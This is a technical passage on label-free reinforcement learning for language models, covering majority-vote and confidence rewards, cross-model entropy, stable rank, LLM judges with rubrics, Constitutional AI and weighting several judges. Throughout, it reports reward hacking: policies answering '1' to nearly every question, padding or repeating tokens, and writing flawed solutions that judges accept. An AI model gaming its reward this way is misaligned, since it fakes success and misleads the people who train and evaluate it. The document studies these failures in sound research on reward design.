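| Negative entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(\pi_t)$ |
| Sequence probability | $\prod_t \pi_t(y_t)$ |
| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log \pi_t(y_t)$ |

With a vocabulary of two tokens, an even split has an entropy of 0.69 and a self-certainty of 0. A 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.33 and a self-certainty of 0.51. Both measures depend on how concentrated the distribution is, regardless of which token the policy picks, while the last two rewards depend only on the chosen tokens.

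### When the most common answer is wrong

Suppose the right answer to a maths problem is 18. Of 16 samples, seven answer 12, five answer 18, and the other four each give a different number. The seven responses answering 12 receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, so each response answering 12 gets a weight of +1.13 and every other response gets −0.88. Training therefore discourages each correct response as much as each of the four stray ones.

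In the exact solution for training with a KL penalty, each round of training multiplies the odds of the winning answer by $e$. This assumes that the samples reflect the policy's probabilities, the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 1, and each round starts from the policy that the previous round produced.

| Answer | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 44% | 68% | 85% | 94% |
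| 18 (right) | 31% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| All others | 25% | 14% | 7% | 3% |

If the KL penalty always referred to the original policy, the wrong answer would stop at 68 per cent.

If 18 had received the seven votes, the same arithmetic would have raised it to 94 per cent. This is how voting can improve a model without any labels. For example, a policy might answer ten questions, with seven of its 16 samples right on each of eight questions and the votes in the table on the other two. Its average accuracy starts at 41 per cent, but voting picks the right answer on those eight, so training can raise accuracy towards 80 per cent.

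Drawing more samples makes the vote more reliable only if the right answer is already the most probable one. *Label-free steering* (2026) gives a bound for that case. If the right answer leads every other answer by at least $\Delta$ in probability, there are $K$ possible answers and the policy draws $G$ samples, then

$$P(\text{vote is wrong}) \le (K - 1)\, e^{-G\Delta^2/2}$$

For a lead of 0.125 and six possible answers, the bound is 0.2 per cent with 1,000 samples. With 16 samples it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. By the same argument, if a wrong answer leads, more samples make the vote more likely to pick it. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a case. A small Qwen model was trained on problems from AIME 2025, an American maths competition, and its votes were almost all wrong from the start. During training, the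 share of samples agreeing with the vote approached 100 per cent and accuracy fell to zero.

### Sharpening what the model already favours

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) argues that all of these rewards sharpen the policy's initial distribution. For majority voting, the paper proves that the probability of the initially most common answer converges to 1, provided that this answer keeps winning the vote and each update makes real progress. In a test on four problems, with 1,024 samples per vote, the leading answers' shares rose from between 7 and 15 per cent of the samples to between 98.5 and 99.8 per cent after 50 steps.

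Confidence rewards produce a similar effect. For instance, one round of training on the average log-probability gives

$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/(\lambda T)}$$

Among responses of equal length, raising probabilities to a power above 1 makes the likely ones even more likely. He et al. give only a proof sketch for the entropy and probability rewards, and it doesn't apply to self-certainty, so their claim about every method rests partly on experiments.

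In one experiment, a model was trained separately on each of 25 maths problems, with the average log-probability as the reward. The model's preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, training made the model more confident in the answer it already had.

Sharpening on one problem can still help with another. He and colleagues trained a model on six problems where the highest-scoring sample was usually wrong, and its answers to two unseen problems went from wrong to right. Those two were favourable choices, because training on them directly had also corrected the model's answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) looks for an explanation by examining whether the errors in the votes across a whole batch of questions share a common component. If wrong votes on different questions push the policy in unrelated directions, much of their effect should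 cancel, but a shared error would accumulate.

### Three ways of failing

He and colleagues then compared majority voting and the four rewards in the table of formulas on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model, using about 17,000 maths problems. At first, majority voting matched or exceeded training on the correct answers. Later, the voting reward kept rising while accuracy on competition problems fell. Varying the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples changed when accuracy began to fall, but it eventually fell in nearly every setting. The most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

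The rewards failed in three ways:

- Self-certainty and majority voting declined gradually and lasted longest.
- Sequence probability led to ever shorter answers, since every extra token lowers the product.
- Negative entropy and average log-probability led to repetition. Take 50 tokens at probability 0.9, with an average log-probability of −0.105, and add 150 repeated tokens at probability 0.99. The average rises to −0.034.

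Dividing by length removes the incentive to be brief but creates an incentive to pad. Majority voting avoids both because it depends only on the final answer, but the policy can exploit that too. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), the same Qwen model learned under majority voting to answer "1" to almost every question. Its training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 per cent, which is about the share of questions whose correct answer was 1. The paper's remedy excludes the answer tokens from the update, so that the reward acts on the reasoning and doesn't directly reinforce a particular answer.

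The theorem from He and colleagues does not predict this collapse. If the answer that initially won the vote on each question took over, accuracy would settle at the share of those answers that were correct. For the model to answer "1" to every question, the winning answers have to change, but the theorem assumes they stay the same. That assumption held when the model trained on one problem at a time, but a model that trains on thousands of problems can learn a habit from some of them and apply it to all.

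The effect of dataset size fits this explanation. When He and colleagues trained for 600 steps on subsets of different sizes, runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. The policy's KL divergence from its starting point was about twice as large with 512 problems as with 32. In another run, they chose 32 problems where the initial vote was nearly always wrong. The votes on those problems stayed wrong, but accuracy on two other benchmarks improved. A small training set can therefore limit the damage to the model's performance on other problems, even if the answers it trains on stay wrong.

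### How the starting model affects collapse

He et al. propose testing a starting model by how many steps it can train before collapsing. The Model Collapse Step is the training step at which the accuracy of the voting reward, measured against the reward an answer key would give, falls below 1 per cent. Across seven models, it ranged from 14 to 195 under deliberately aggressive settings. Models that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. The test used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models on correct answers.

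The test is described as needing no ground-truth labels, but its definition compares the reward with the truth, so applying it requires the correct answers. The test also helps a developer choose a model before training, but not decide when to stop a particular run. Without an answer key, a developer could still watch for one answer spreading across unrelated questions, or for sudden changes in response length. A gradual decline would be harder to notice.

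Rahman, Shen and colleagues' *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (April 2026) also found that the starting model matters most. They trained Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 problems in maths, science or graph puzzles. Majority voting brought lasting improvement only to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had an extra trillion tokens of maths-related pretraining and was tested only on maths and science. A general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on science for a while, then converged on a single output after about 500 steps. Training on self-certainty collapsed in every setting, although self-certainty was among the more durable rewards in He and colleagues' shorter comparison.

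Even these runs used some labels, because Rahman and colleagues first needed an answer key to remove the problems that a model always or never solved. A developer without an answer key would have a less suitable mixture of problems.

Another of their experiments suggests that wrong labels alone do not explain the collapse. They replaced some correct answers in an answer key with the model's own most common wrong answers, then trained on it. Qwen models still improved on maths and science with up to 70 per cent of the answers replaced. Those errors stayed fixed during training, whereas the result of a vote changes as the policy changes and can reward whatever habit the policy has just acquired.

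Rahman and colleagues also found a way to make majority voting work for a Llama model on which it had failed. They trained the base version on 52 billion tokens of maths text, then fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with worked reasoning. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning did not help under majority voting. They attribute the difference to whether a model's reasoning supports its answers, as rated by a language model. The worked solutions all had correct final answers, so this method uses labelled data before the label-free stage begins.

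*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It proves that, in its setting, repeatedly rewarding a model's high-confidence outputs makes the influence of a poor starting model fade exponentially. The maths experiments don't fit this result well, because the starting model largely determined whether training helped and how long the gains lasted.

### Looking for evidence outside the current answer

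Some methods keep the self-generated reward but make it harder to earn. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes several that compare answers across rephrased versions of a question, and one that delayed collapse by filtering out questions with inconsistent answers. In *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026) replace self-certainty with a reward based on the size of the model's gradients. They report more stable training than with self-certainty, and gains of 3.31 per cent on maths and 1.91 per cent on code.

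Another option is to have the model judge whether its own answer is correct and use that verdict as the reward. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The reward's accuracy fell around step 200, as the policy began to exploit the checker, but later recovered while the true success rate kept rising. An instruction-tuned model improved from just above 60 per cent to over 80 per cent. Checking a sum is much easier than finding it, so the verdict adds information that the original answer lacked. But a model that has wrongly learned that ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets would probably make the same mistake when checking its reply.

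### Cross-Model Entropy

Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, take the probabilities from a second model. The policy writes a response and the second model, called the verifier, reads it without writing anything. In its simplest form, the reward is the response's average log-probability under the verifier:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_{\mathrm{ver}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

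The main experiments score each token separately. The two models may divide text into different tokens, so Gorbett and Shirazi match the tokens by character position.

They trained models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on open-ended prompts, usually with a verifier from another model family. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared each trained model's responses to 805 new prompts with those of the model it started from. The table gives the trained model's average win rate, counting ties as half a win.

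| Starting model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, pretrained | 71.4% |
| OLMo-1B, fine-tuned on demonstrations | 61.4% |
| Gemma-3-1B, pretrained | 61.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, pretrained | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction-tuned | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, instruction-tuned | 52.5% |

With 805 prompts, the margin of error is roughly 3.5 points, so the last two results are hard to distinguish from no improvement. Gorbett and Shirazi also say the method "matches" direct preference optimization on OLMo, but their model won only 44.0 per cent of the direct comparisons. The two models' win rates were closer when each was compared with a separate reference model, at 36.2 and 37.6 per cent.

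Using a second model accounts for only part of the gain. In tests on the pretrained Qwen model, the win rate was 70.0 per cent with the best verifier, 63.0 per cent with a verifier identical to the starting model, and 55.8 per cent with a randomly weighted one. More capable verifiers generally did better, which supports the idea that their probabilities are informative about quality.

Independence does prevent one kind of exploitation. The policy can't raise its reward merely by giving the same answer in every sample, because the verifier's probabilities do not depend on how often the policy says something. But the policy can still learn what the verifier finds likely. For the total log-probability of a response, the expected reward is

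$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ver}}(y \mid x)\big] = -H(\pi) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ver}})$$

The KL term pulls the policy towards the verifier, and the entropy term pushes it to concentrate on fewer responses. Suppose the verifier assigns the four ibuprofen replies probabilities of 60 per cent for A, 30 for the refusal D, 8 for B and 2 for C. A policy that copies these probabilities earns −0.95 on average, while one that always writes A earns −0.51. The policy therefore maximises its reward by always writing the reply the verifier rates most probable, even if that reply is wrong. Models from different families may also make the same errors, since their training data includes much of the same web text.

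Gorbett and Shirazi say that a KL penalty limits drift towards the verifier, but the weight listed in their appendix is zero. They trained for one pass through 5,000 prompts and acknowledge that longer training might cause drift or collapse. Some responses had already become worse. Asked for the capital of Australia, the original Qwen model answered "Canberra" and stopped. The trained model added that Canberra was Australia's largest city, lay on the northern coast and had over 3 million people. All three additions are false but read like an encyclopedia entry.

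### Stable rank

A different kind of reward uses a model's hidden states, which are its activations at each token. Tang and Yang (2025), in *SR-GRPO*, propose stable rank, which measures how many directions the activations spread across. They put the final-layer states for a response into a matrix with one row per token and compute its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure the matrix's size along different directions:

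$$\mathrm{SR} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Singular values of 3, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.22, while three equal values give 3. Tang and Yang expect good responses to spread their information over more directions and poor ones to collapse onto a few. Hidden states contain information about quality. *Right Makes Might* (2026) cites work in which a simple probe on them predicted reward nearly as well as a full reward model. Unlike the probe, stable rank is a fixed formula, not fitted to labels.

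On RewardBench, choosing the response with the higher stable rank gave 84.04 per cent accuracy with Qwen3-8B, barely above the 83.70 per cent from asking the same model for a score. With four smaller or older models, stable rank was 67 to 76 per cent accurate and beat every prompted method tested. It also helped in best-of-16 selection, where a small Llama model's average accuracy on maths and science was 26.5 per cent, against 19.8 per cent for a random choice among the samples.

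Tang and Yang then used stable rank as a reward for reinforcement learning. They computed it with a frozen copy of the starting model, so the policy couldn't raise its reward by changing its own hidden states. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The chat column contains Elo ratings, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| Reward | Science and knowledge | Maths | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 28.0% | 1036.2 |
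| Small Skywork reward model | 31.4% | 27.3% | 1043.3 |
| The model's own 1–5 score | 31.6% | 30.0% | 1041.2 |
| Log-likelihood under the model | 33.1% | 29.1% | 1040.9 |
| Stable rank | 34.5% | 32.4% | 1062.4 |

Stable rank did best in every column, but most of its maths gain comes from four extra correct answers. The maths average gives equal weight to four benchmarks, one with only 30 problems and another with 40. Three more correct answers on the 30-problem benchmark and one more on the 40-problem benchmark account for about 3.1 of the 4.4 points gained.

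Freezing the model that computes stable rank prevents training from changing how text is scored, but the policy can still learn to write text that scores well. Tang and Yang found that stable rank tends to favour coherent, concise responses and is sensitive to words such as "however" and "because". A policy could learn to insert those words without reasoning any better. Stable rank also doesn't measure factual accuracy, so a detailed, well-organised explanation of wrong medical advice might score as highly as one of correct advice.

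### Questions without a single answer

Voting suits maths because correct solutions end in the same number, while mistakes can lead to many different ones. In open-ended writing, good responses may vary more than bad ones. For example, good letters of condolence differ widely, while stock letters and refusals are much the same every time.

A method called EMPO groups open-ended responses by meaning and rewards each one according to the size of its group. Suppose that of 16 replies to the ibuprofen question, five refuse and the other eleven give useful advice in three groups of four, four and three. Each refusal earns 5/16, more than any useful reply. Merging all the useful replies into one group would reverse the result, so the choice of grouping rule partly determines what counts as agreement. EMPO skips questions where the meanings vary too much or too little, which avoids some bad rewards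 but also leaves out questions that have many good answers.

Confidence rewards need no such rule and work on any text, but they favour predictable wording. Gorbett and Shirazi report that an entropy reward gave the pretrained Qwen model a win rate of 58.0 per cent over its starting point, little better than the random verifier's 55.8. For the two instruction-tuned models, the win rates were 50.5 and 51.7 per cent. They note in their limitations that they did not run this baseline directly, so these figures need confirmation.

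Stable rank and Cross-Model Entropy are better suited to open-ended prompts, though the evidence is limited. Stable rank's gain of 26 Elo points corresponds to winning about 54 per cent of comparisons. Both methods also relied on language models to judge open-ended responses, and a judge that favours fluent, familiar text, as the reward does, could miss a collapse that checking against an answer key would reveal.

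## Scoring text against written criteria

With a judge, a developer can reward a particular quality, which confidence and agreement rewards don't allow. The developer writes a question such as "Is the advice medically correct?" and uses the judge's answer as the reward.

### From a criterion to a number

The prompt to a judge usually contains the user's question, the reply, one or more criteria and the required form of the answer. If the judge writes a mark out of 5, many replies will get a 4. Averaging the possible marks, weighted by their token probabilities, gives a more informative score. A reply with a 60% probability of "4" and a 40% probability of "5" scores 4.4, while one with 90% on "4" and 10% on "3" scores 3.9. For a yes-or-no question, the score can be the probability of "Yes".

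A rubric with several criteria also needs a rule for combining the answers. With weights $w_k$ and probabilities of "Yes" $p_k$, two common choices are

$$S_{\mathrm{avg}} = \sum_k w_k\, p_k, \qquad S_{\log} = \sum_k w_k \log p_k$$

The table shows how two judges score the careful reply A and the fluent but wrong reply C about ibuprofen on a three-item rubric. The probabilities are invented. Only one judge has learned that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure.

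| Criterion | Weight | A, informed judge | C, informed judge | A, uninformed judge | C, uninformed judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the advice medically correct? | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Does the reply answer the question? | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Is the reply easy to follow? | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| $S_{\mathrm{avg}}$ | | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| $S_{\log}$ | | −0.09 | −1.54 | −0.32 | −0.22 |

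The uninformed judge can assess only the tone of each reply, and C sounds more certain, so C wins under both rules. Giving accuracy more weight makes the result worse, since weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 increase C's lead in the average from 0.07 to 0.09.

The logarithmic rule makes it harder for other qualities to compensate for a failed criterion. The informed judge's −1.54 for C converts back to a probability of 0.21, well below the average of 0.49.

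The developer could instead write the fact into the criterion: "Does the reply warn that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure?" A judge that doesn't know this fact can still check whether the reply includes the warning. But someone who knows the answer then has to write a new criterion for each question, while the general criterion works for any medical question the judge knows enough to assess.

### Constitutional AI

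The use of written principles as a training signal for assistants goes back to Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels about harm. They first had a model criticise and rewrite its own replies according to a list of principles, and fine-tuned it on the rewrites. They then used the principles to produce a reward.

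"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" trained a reward model on labels from a pretrained model, which was shown a conversation, one principle and two replies, marked (A) and (B). One principle was to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The model's probabilities for (A) and (B) were rescaled to add up to 1, so probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 became a training label of 75 per cent for (A). Each comparison used one of 16 principles, drawn at random, which made the reward model more robust than using a single principle throughout.

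Bai and colleagues did not use the judge's verdicts directly as the reward. They trained a reward model on 182,831 such labels for harmlessness, mixed with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a label of $p$ for one pair pulls the reward gap towards

$$\Delta = \log \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

so 75 per cent corresponds to a gap of 1.1. When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, it nearly always ended up close to certain, and a label of 99 per cent corresponds to a gap of 4.6. The team therefore moved any label outside the range of 40 to 60 per cent to the nearest end of that range, which limits the target gap to 0.41. Without this step, the assistant learned to give more extreme replies.

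Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistants as more harmless than one trained on human labels for both qualities. Part of that difference may come from a change in instructions. The older human labels probably rewarded evasive replies, while the crowdworkers in the new tests were told to prefer a reply that explained its objection. Training for too long made the assistant preachy, and it told people they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, and rewriting a few sentences is much easier than collecting human labels again.

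Developers can train a reward model on a judge's verdicts, which is known as distillation. The judge then runs only once per training pair, and the reward model does the later scoring with less compute. However, the reward model can make its own errors on unfamiliar replies, and changing a principle means labelling the data again. Using the judge directly requires at least one more model call for every sample, but the developer can change the criteria at any time.

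### Reward from a single question

Rentschler and Roberts use the judge directly. Their prompt contains the maths problem, the policy's full solution, the final answer that a program extracted from it, and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the log-probability of "Yes". For several questions or judges, they use the weighted sum of logarithms above, with a further weight for each judge.

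On GSM8K, accuracy closely followed that of an otherwise identical training run that used the answer key. The judge was the policy itself, so it changed during training, but a frozen copy of the starting model worked about as well. Changing the judge generally affected accuracy less than changing the policy. With two small judges, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, accuracy peaked and then began to decline.

When accuracy collapsed late in training, the solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer or calling it the only logical conclusion. In one problem, a customer has ordered $15 of food and needs to spend $18 for free delivery. The policy began with the answer 12, added up the order as $18, and wrote "18 − 18 + 12 = 12". Rentschler and Roberts attribute such failures to the judge's tendency to agree with what it reads. Averaging four judges made the reward smoother but did not prevent the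 collapse, because most of them accepted the same bad solutions.

Accuracy stayed stable when the judge's prompt included the correct answer for 10 per cent of the training questions, and declined only slightly with 1 per cent.

The logarithm may help explain why so few answers were enough. A judge given the correct answer might assign a right solution a probability of 0.99 and a wrong one 0.0001, a difference of 9.2 in reward. Without the answer, it might assign them 0.99 and 0.90, a difference of 0.1. Unlike standard GRPO, this method doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation, so one question with an answer could outweigh dozens without one.

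The wording of the question put to the judge also affects what the policy learns. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in the policy's prompt during training and replaced it with a random number at test time. A policy rewarded for correct answers learned to justify whatever number it saw. When the judge instead assessed whether the solution led logically from the problem to an answer, even a wrong one, the policy mostly ignored the random number and solved over 80 per cent of the problems.

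They also tried questions about whether an answer relied only on a supplied passage. Adding these questions to training that also used an answer key raised accuracy from 61.8 to 70.4 per cent on FaithEval, a test in which the passage contradicts common knowledge, but average accuracy on ordinary reading questions fell from 62.1 to 57.0 per cent. The answer key was still part of the reward, and one of the judge's questions contained the correct answer, although the paper describes the FaithEval gain as possible without labels.

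### Learning the criteria from examples

People can often choose between two replies more easily than they can explain the choice. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, derive written criteria from such choices. Their method, also known as Auto-Rubric, comes from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab and Ant Group:

1. Show a language model a pair of replies and the recorded preference, and have it write criteria that explain the choice.
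2. Have a judge apply those criteria to the same pair. If it picks the wrong reply, revise the criteria and try again, up to ten times.
3. After every ten pairs, pool the new criteria with the existing ones and select a subset with little overlap.
4. Stop when new pairs add almost nothing, then group the criteria under five headings.

To measure overlap, they convert each criterion into a vector that represents its meaning. With $m$ criteria as the columns of a matrix $E$, they choose the subset that gives the highest value of

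$$C = \frac{1}{2} \log \det\Big(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 m}\, E^\top E\Big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. A single criterion of length 1 scores 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves the score at 0.80, while adding an unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10. The process stopped after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria.

The table gives accuracy on RewardBench 2 with three models as judges.

| Criteria | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Claude 4 Sonnet |
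|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 75.6% | 86.7% |
| Expert-written prompt from Arena-Hard | 78.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method | 79.7% | 82.6% | 86.2% |
| Learned from 70 pairs | 80.9% | 82.3% | 86.9% |

With the learned criteria, the smallest judge, Qwen3-8B, beat a Skywork reward model of the same size, which scored 78.2 per cent after training on 26 million pairs. Xie and colleagues describe this as a 370,000-fold reduction in data. But Qwen3-8B scored 74.4 per cent without any criteria because of its earlier training, so the 70 pairs added only 6.5 points. Another Skywork model, trained on more data, scored 86.5 per cent. Claude gained almost nothing from the learned criteria on this benchmark, and the expert-written prompt worked slightly better for the 32-billion-parameter judge. Across four benchmarks, though, the learned criteria had the best average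 with each judge.

Criteria learned from GPT-4's preferences did nearly as well as those learned from human preferences, averaging 84.4 per cent against 84.6 per cent with the smallest judge. The examples may mainly help the judge apply standards it has already learned. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's ability limits the results, and that criteria from general chat may miss what matters in specialised fields. A rubric learned from everyday conversations could well include factual accuracy, but the judge would still need medical knowledge to check a claim about ibuprofen.

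### When the judge cannot answer the question

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much this lack of knowledge matters in practice. They used 160 questions that finance professionals wrote and answered, spending about an hour on each. The team added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, after finding that 15 of its 40 reference answers, written by GPT-4, were wrong or badly reasoned. Six models answered all the questions, and three annotators marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect. The team excluded the 14 per cent on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

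Five of the models then acted as judges. Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement with the annotators using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. If the observed rate is 80 per cent and the expected rate is 50 per cent, kappa is 0.6.

The table covers the questions that GPT-4o could answer, and separates those each judge had itself answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

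| Reference answer given to the judge | All questions | Judge had answered correctly | Judge had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Written by GPT-4o and confirmed as correct | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Human answer, deliberately altered to be wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Without a reference, agreement was low on questions the judge had got wrong, 0.34 below agreement on those it had got right. With a human reference the gap was 0.17, so missing knowledge probably accounts for much of the original gap. The rest may be because those questions were harder to mark. Using the judge's own answer as the reference doesn't supply the missing knowledge. When GPT-4o did this in pairwise comparisons, its kappa was only 0.16 on questions it couldn't answer.

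A correct reference could matter more than the judge's size. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 could give better judgments with human references than GPT-4o could without them. Wrong references were worse than none, and they misled judges even on questions the judges had answered correctly themselves. A developer who generates references with another model therefore needs to check them.

Reference answers can be correct but incomplete. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that rely only on references give low scores to correct answers the references omit, and averaging several judges cannot remove an error they share.

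The judges in *No Free Labels* are models from 2024 or earlier, and current models could answer more of the questions. But developers also want to train models on problems that even the newest judge cannot solve.

### Position, length and familiar style

Some of a judge's errors have little to do with knowledge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists sensitivity to prompt wording and to the order of the replies. Suppose a judge's log-odds in favour of reply A are $\Delta + b$ when A comes first and $\Delta - b$ when it comes second. If $\Delta = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, the judge prefers A with probability 0.82 when A comes first and 0.38 when it comes second. Krumdick and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. Averaging the two log-odds would recover $\Delta$ exactly if the bias were constant.

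Swapping the order of the two replies can't remove a bias towards length, because the longer reply is longer in both orders. Developers can instruct the judge to ignore length. A prompt reproduced in *TrustJudge* (2025) includes this instruction, but it also includes one to consider depth and level of detail, which longer replies tend to have more of.

Xie and colleagues argue that explicit criteria reduce this bias. They used their judge to label preference pairs and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. The trained model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, was 54.2 per cent, rising to 57.0 after a statistical adjustment for style. With labels from a Skywork reward model, the adjustment lowered the win rate from 55.1 to 50.3, which they interpret as a sign that the policy had learned to rely on length. But the same adjustment lowered the original model's win rate from 51.3 to 42.8,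 so Skywork's labels probably did not cause the reliance on length. The Skywork figures also came from another paper. The adjusted 57.0 per cent is still the highest win rate in the comparison.

Judges may also favour their own outputs. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* examines whether a small set of trusted labels can correct such biases. It proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

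Leniency matters particularly with rubrics. For *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian university entrance exams, two people and a judge applied the same yes-or-no criteria to a sample of answers. The kappa was 0.82 between the two people, but 0.69 and 0.64 between the judge and each of them. The judge's most common error was to mark a criterion as met when the people had not. The paper describes this as preferable to excessive strictness when ranking models. In training it could be more harmful than strictness, because the policy would be rewarded for criteria it had not met and learn to repeat whatever earned the reward.

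### When checking is easier than answering

Supporters of judges reply that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. In *SciEx* (2024), a benchmark of university science exams, GPT-4V was far from perfect at solving them, but its marks for whole exams correlated at 0.948 with experts' marks. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the same principle explains why the choice of judge mattered less than the choice of policy. However, a whole-exam mark averages out errors on individual answers, while a reward must be accurate for each one.

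Results are weaker in fields that depend on professional knowledge. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) found that a judge agreed with specialists on 60 per cent of comparisons in mental health and 64 per cent in dietetics, while the specialists agreed with one another on 72 and 75 per cent. Telling the judge to act as an expert raised its agreement by 4 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) also found that automatic marks on a Polish legal qualification exam differed substantially from those of human examiners.

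Checking is easier when the prompt or the reply contains what the judge needs than when the verdict depends on a fact that neither establishes, as with reply C about ibuprofen. With the necessary information available, the judge can repeat a calculation, follow a proof step by step, compare a summary with its source or look for a required warning.

Training taught the policy to produce errors that the judge missed even on GSM8K, where answers are easy to check. A judge that is accurate on ordinary replies may therefore not stay accurate once a policy has trained against it.

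## Combining several imperfect scorers

A developer who doesn't trust any single judge can ask several and average their scores. This works well when the judges make different mistakes. If each judge's error has variance 1 and any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of $n$ judges has an error variance of

$$\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{n}$$

If each judge's error has a variance of 1, averaging ten judges with independent errors reduces the variance to 0.1. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces it only to 0.55, and no number of judges can bring it below 0.5. Rentschler and Roberts ran into this limit when most of their four judges accepted the same bad solutions. A plain average also gives a poor judge as much weight as a good one. To choose better weights without correct answers, developers have to estimate each judge's reliability from its agreement with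 the others.

### Reliability from agreement alone

Suppose three judges mark replies as acceptable (+1) or unacceptable (−1). Half the replies deserve each verdict, and each judge is equally accurate on both halves. Let $a_i$ be the correlation between judge $i$'s verdicts and the truth. A judge with accuracy $p$ has $a = 2p - 1$, so guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. If the judges' errors are independent given the truth, the correlation between two judges is a product:

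$$c_{ij} = a_i a_j \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad a_1^2 = \frac{c_{12}\, c_{13}}{c_{23}}$$

The developer can measure everything on the right-hand side without knowing any correct answers. If $c_{12} = 0.48$, $c_{13} = 0.40$ and $c_{23} = 0.30$, then $a_1^2 = 0.64$ and $a_1 = 0.8$. Dividing the first two correlations by 0.8 gives $a_2 = 0.6$ and $a_3 = 0.5$. The judges are therefore 90, 80 and 75 per cent accurate.

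Reversing the sign of all three values leaves every product unchanged, so judges with accuracies of 10, 20 and 25 per cent would produce the same correlations. Contrast-consistent search had the same ambiguity. The usual solution is to assume that most judges do better than chance. A single judge that does worse than chance then stands out, because its verdicts correlate negatively with the others'.

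Once the accuracies are known, each verdict has a weight of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 2.20, 1.39 and 1.10 for these judges. If the best judge accepts a reply and the other two reject it, the total is −0.29, which corresponds to a 57 per cent chance that the reply is unacceptable. A majority vote would also reject the reply, but it wouldn't show how close the decision was.

### Two judges that both like length

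Now suppose that judges 2 and 3 both favour long replies. Their accuracies stay the same, but they are wrong together on 12.5 per cent of replies instead of 5 per cent, which raises $c_{23}$ from 0.30 to 0.60. The formula now gives correlations with the truth of about 0.57, 0.85 and 0.71.

| Judge | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with a shared liking for length |
|---|---|---|---|
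| 1 | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| 3 | 75% | 75% | 85% |

The best judge gets the lowest estimated accuracy because it disagrees with the other two more than they disagree with each other. When judges 2 and 3 outvote judge 1, the estimated accuracies imply a 95 per cent chance that the pair is right, but the pair is right in only 37.5 per cent of such cases.

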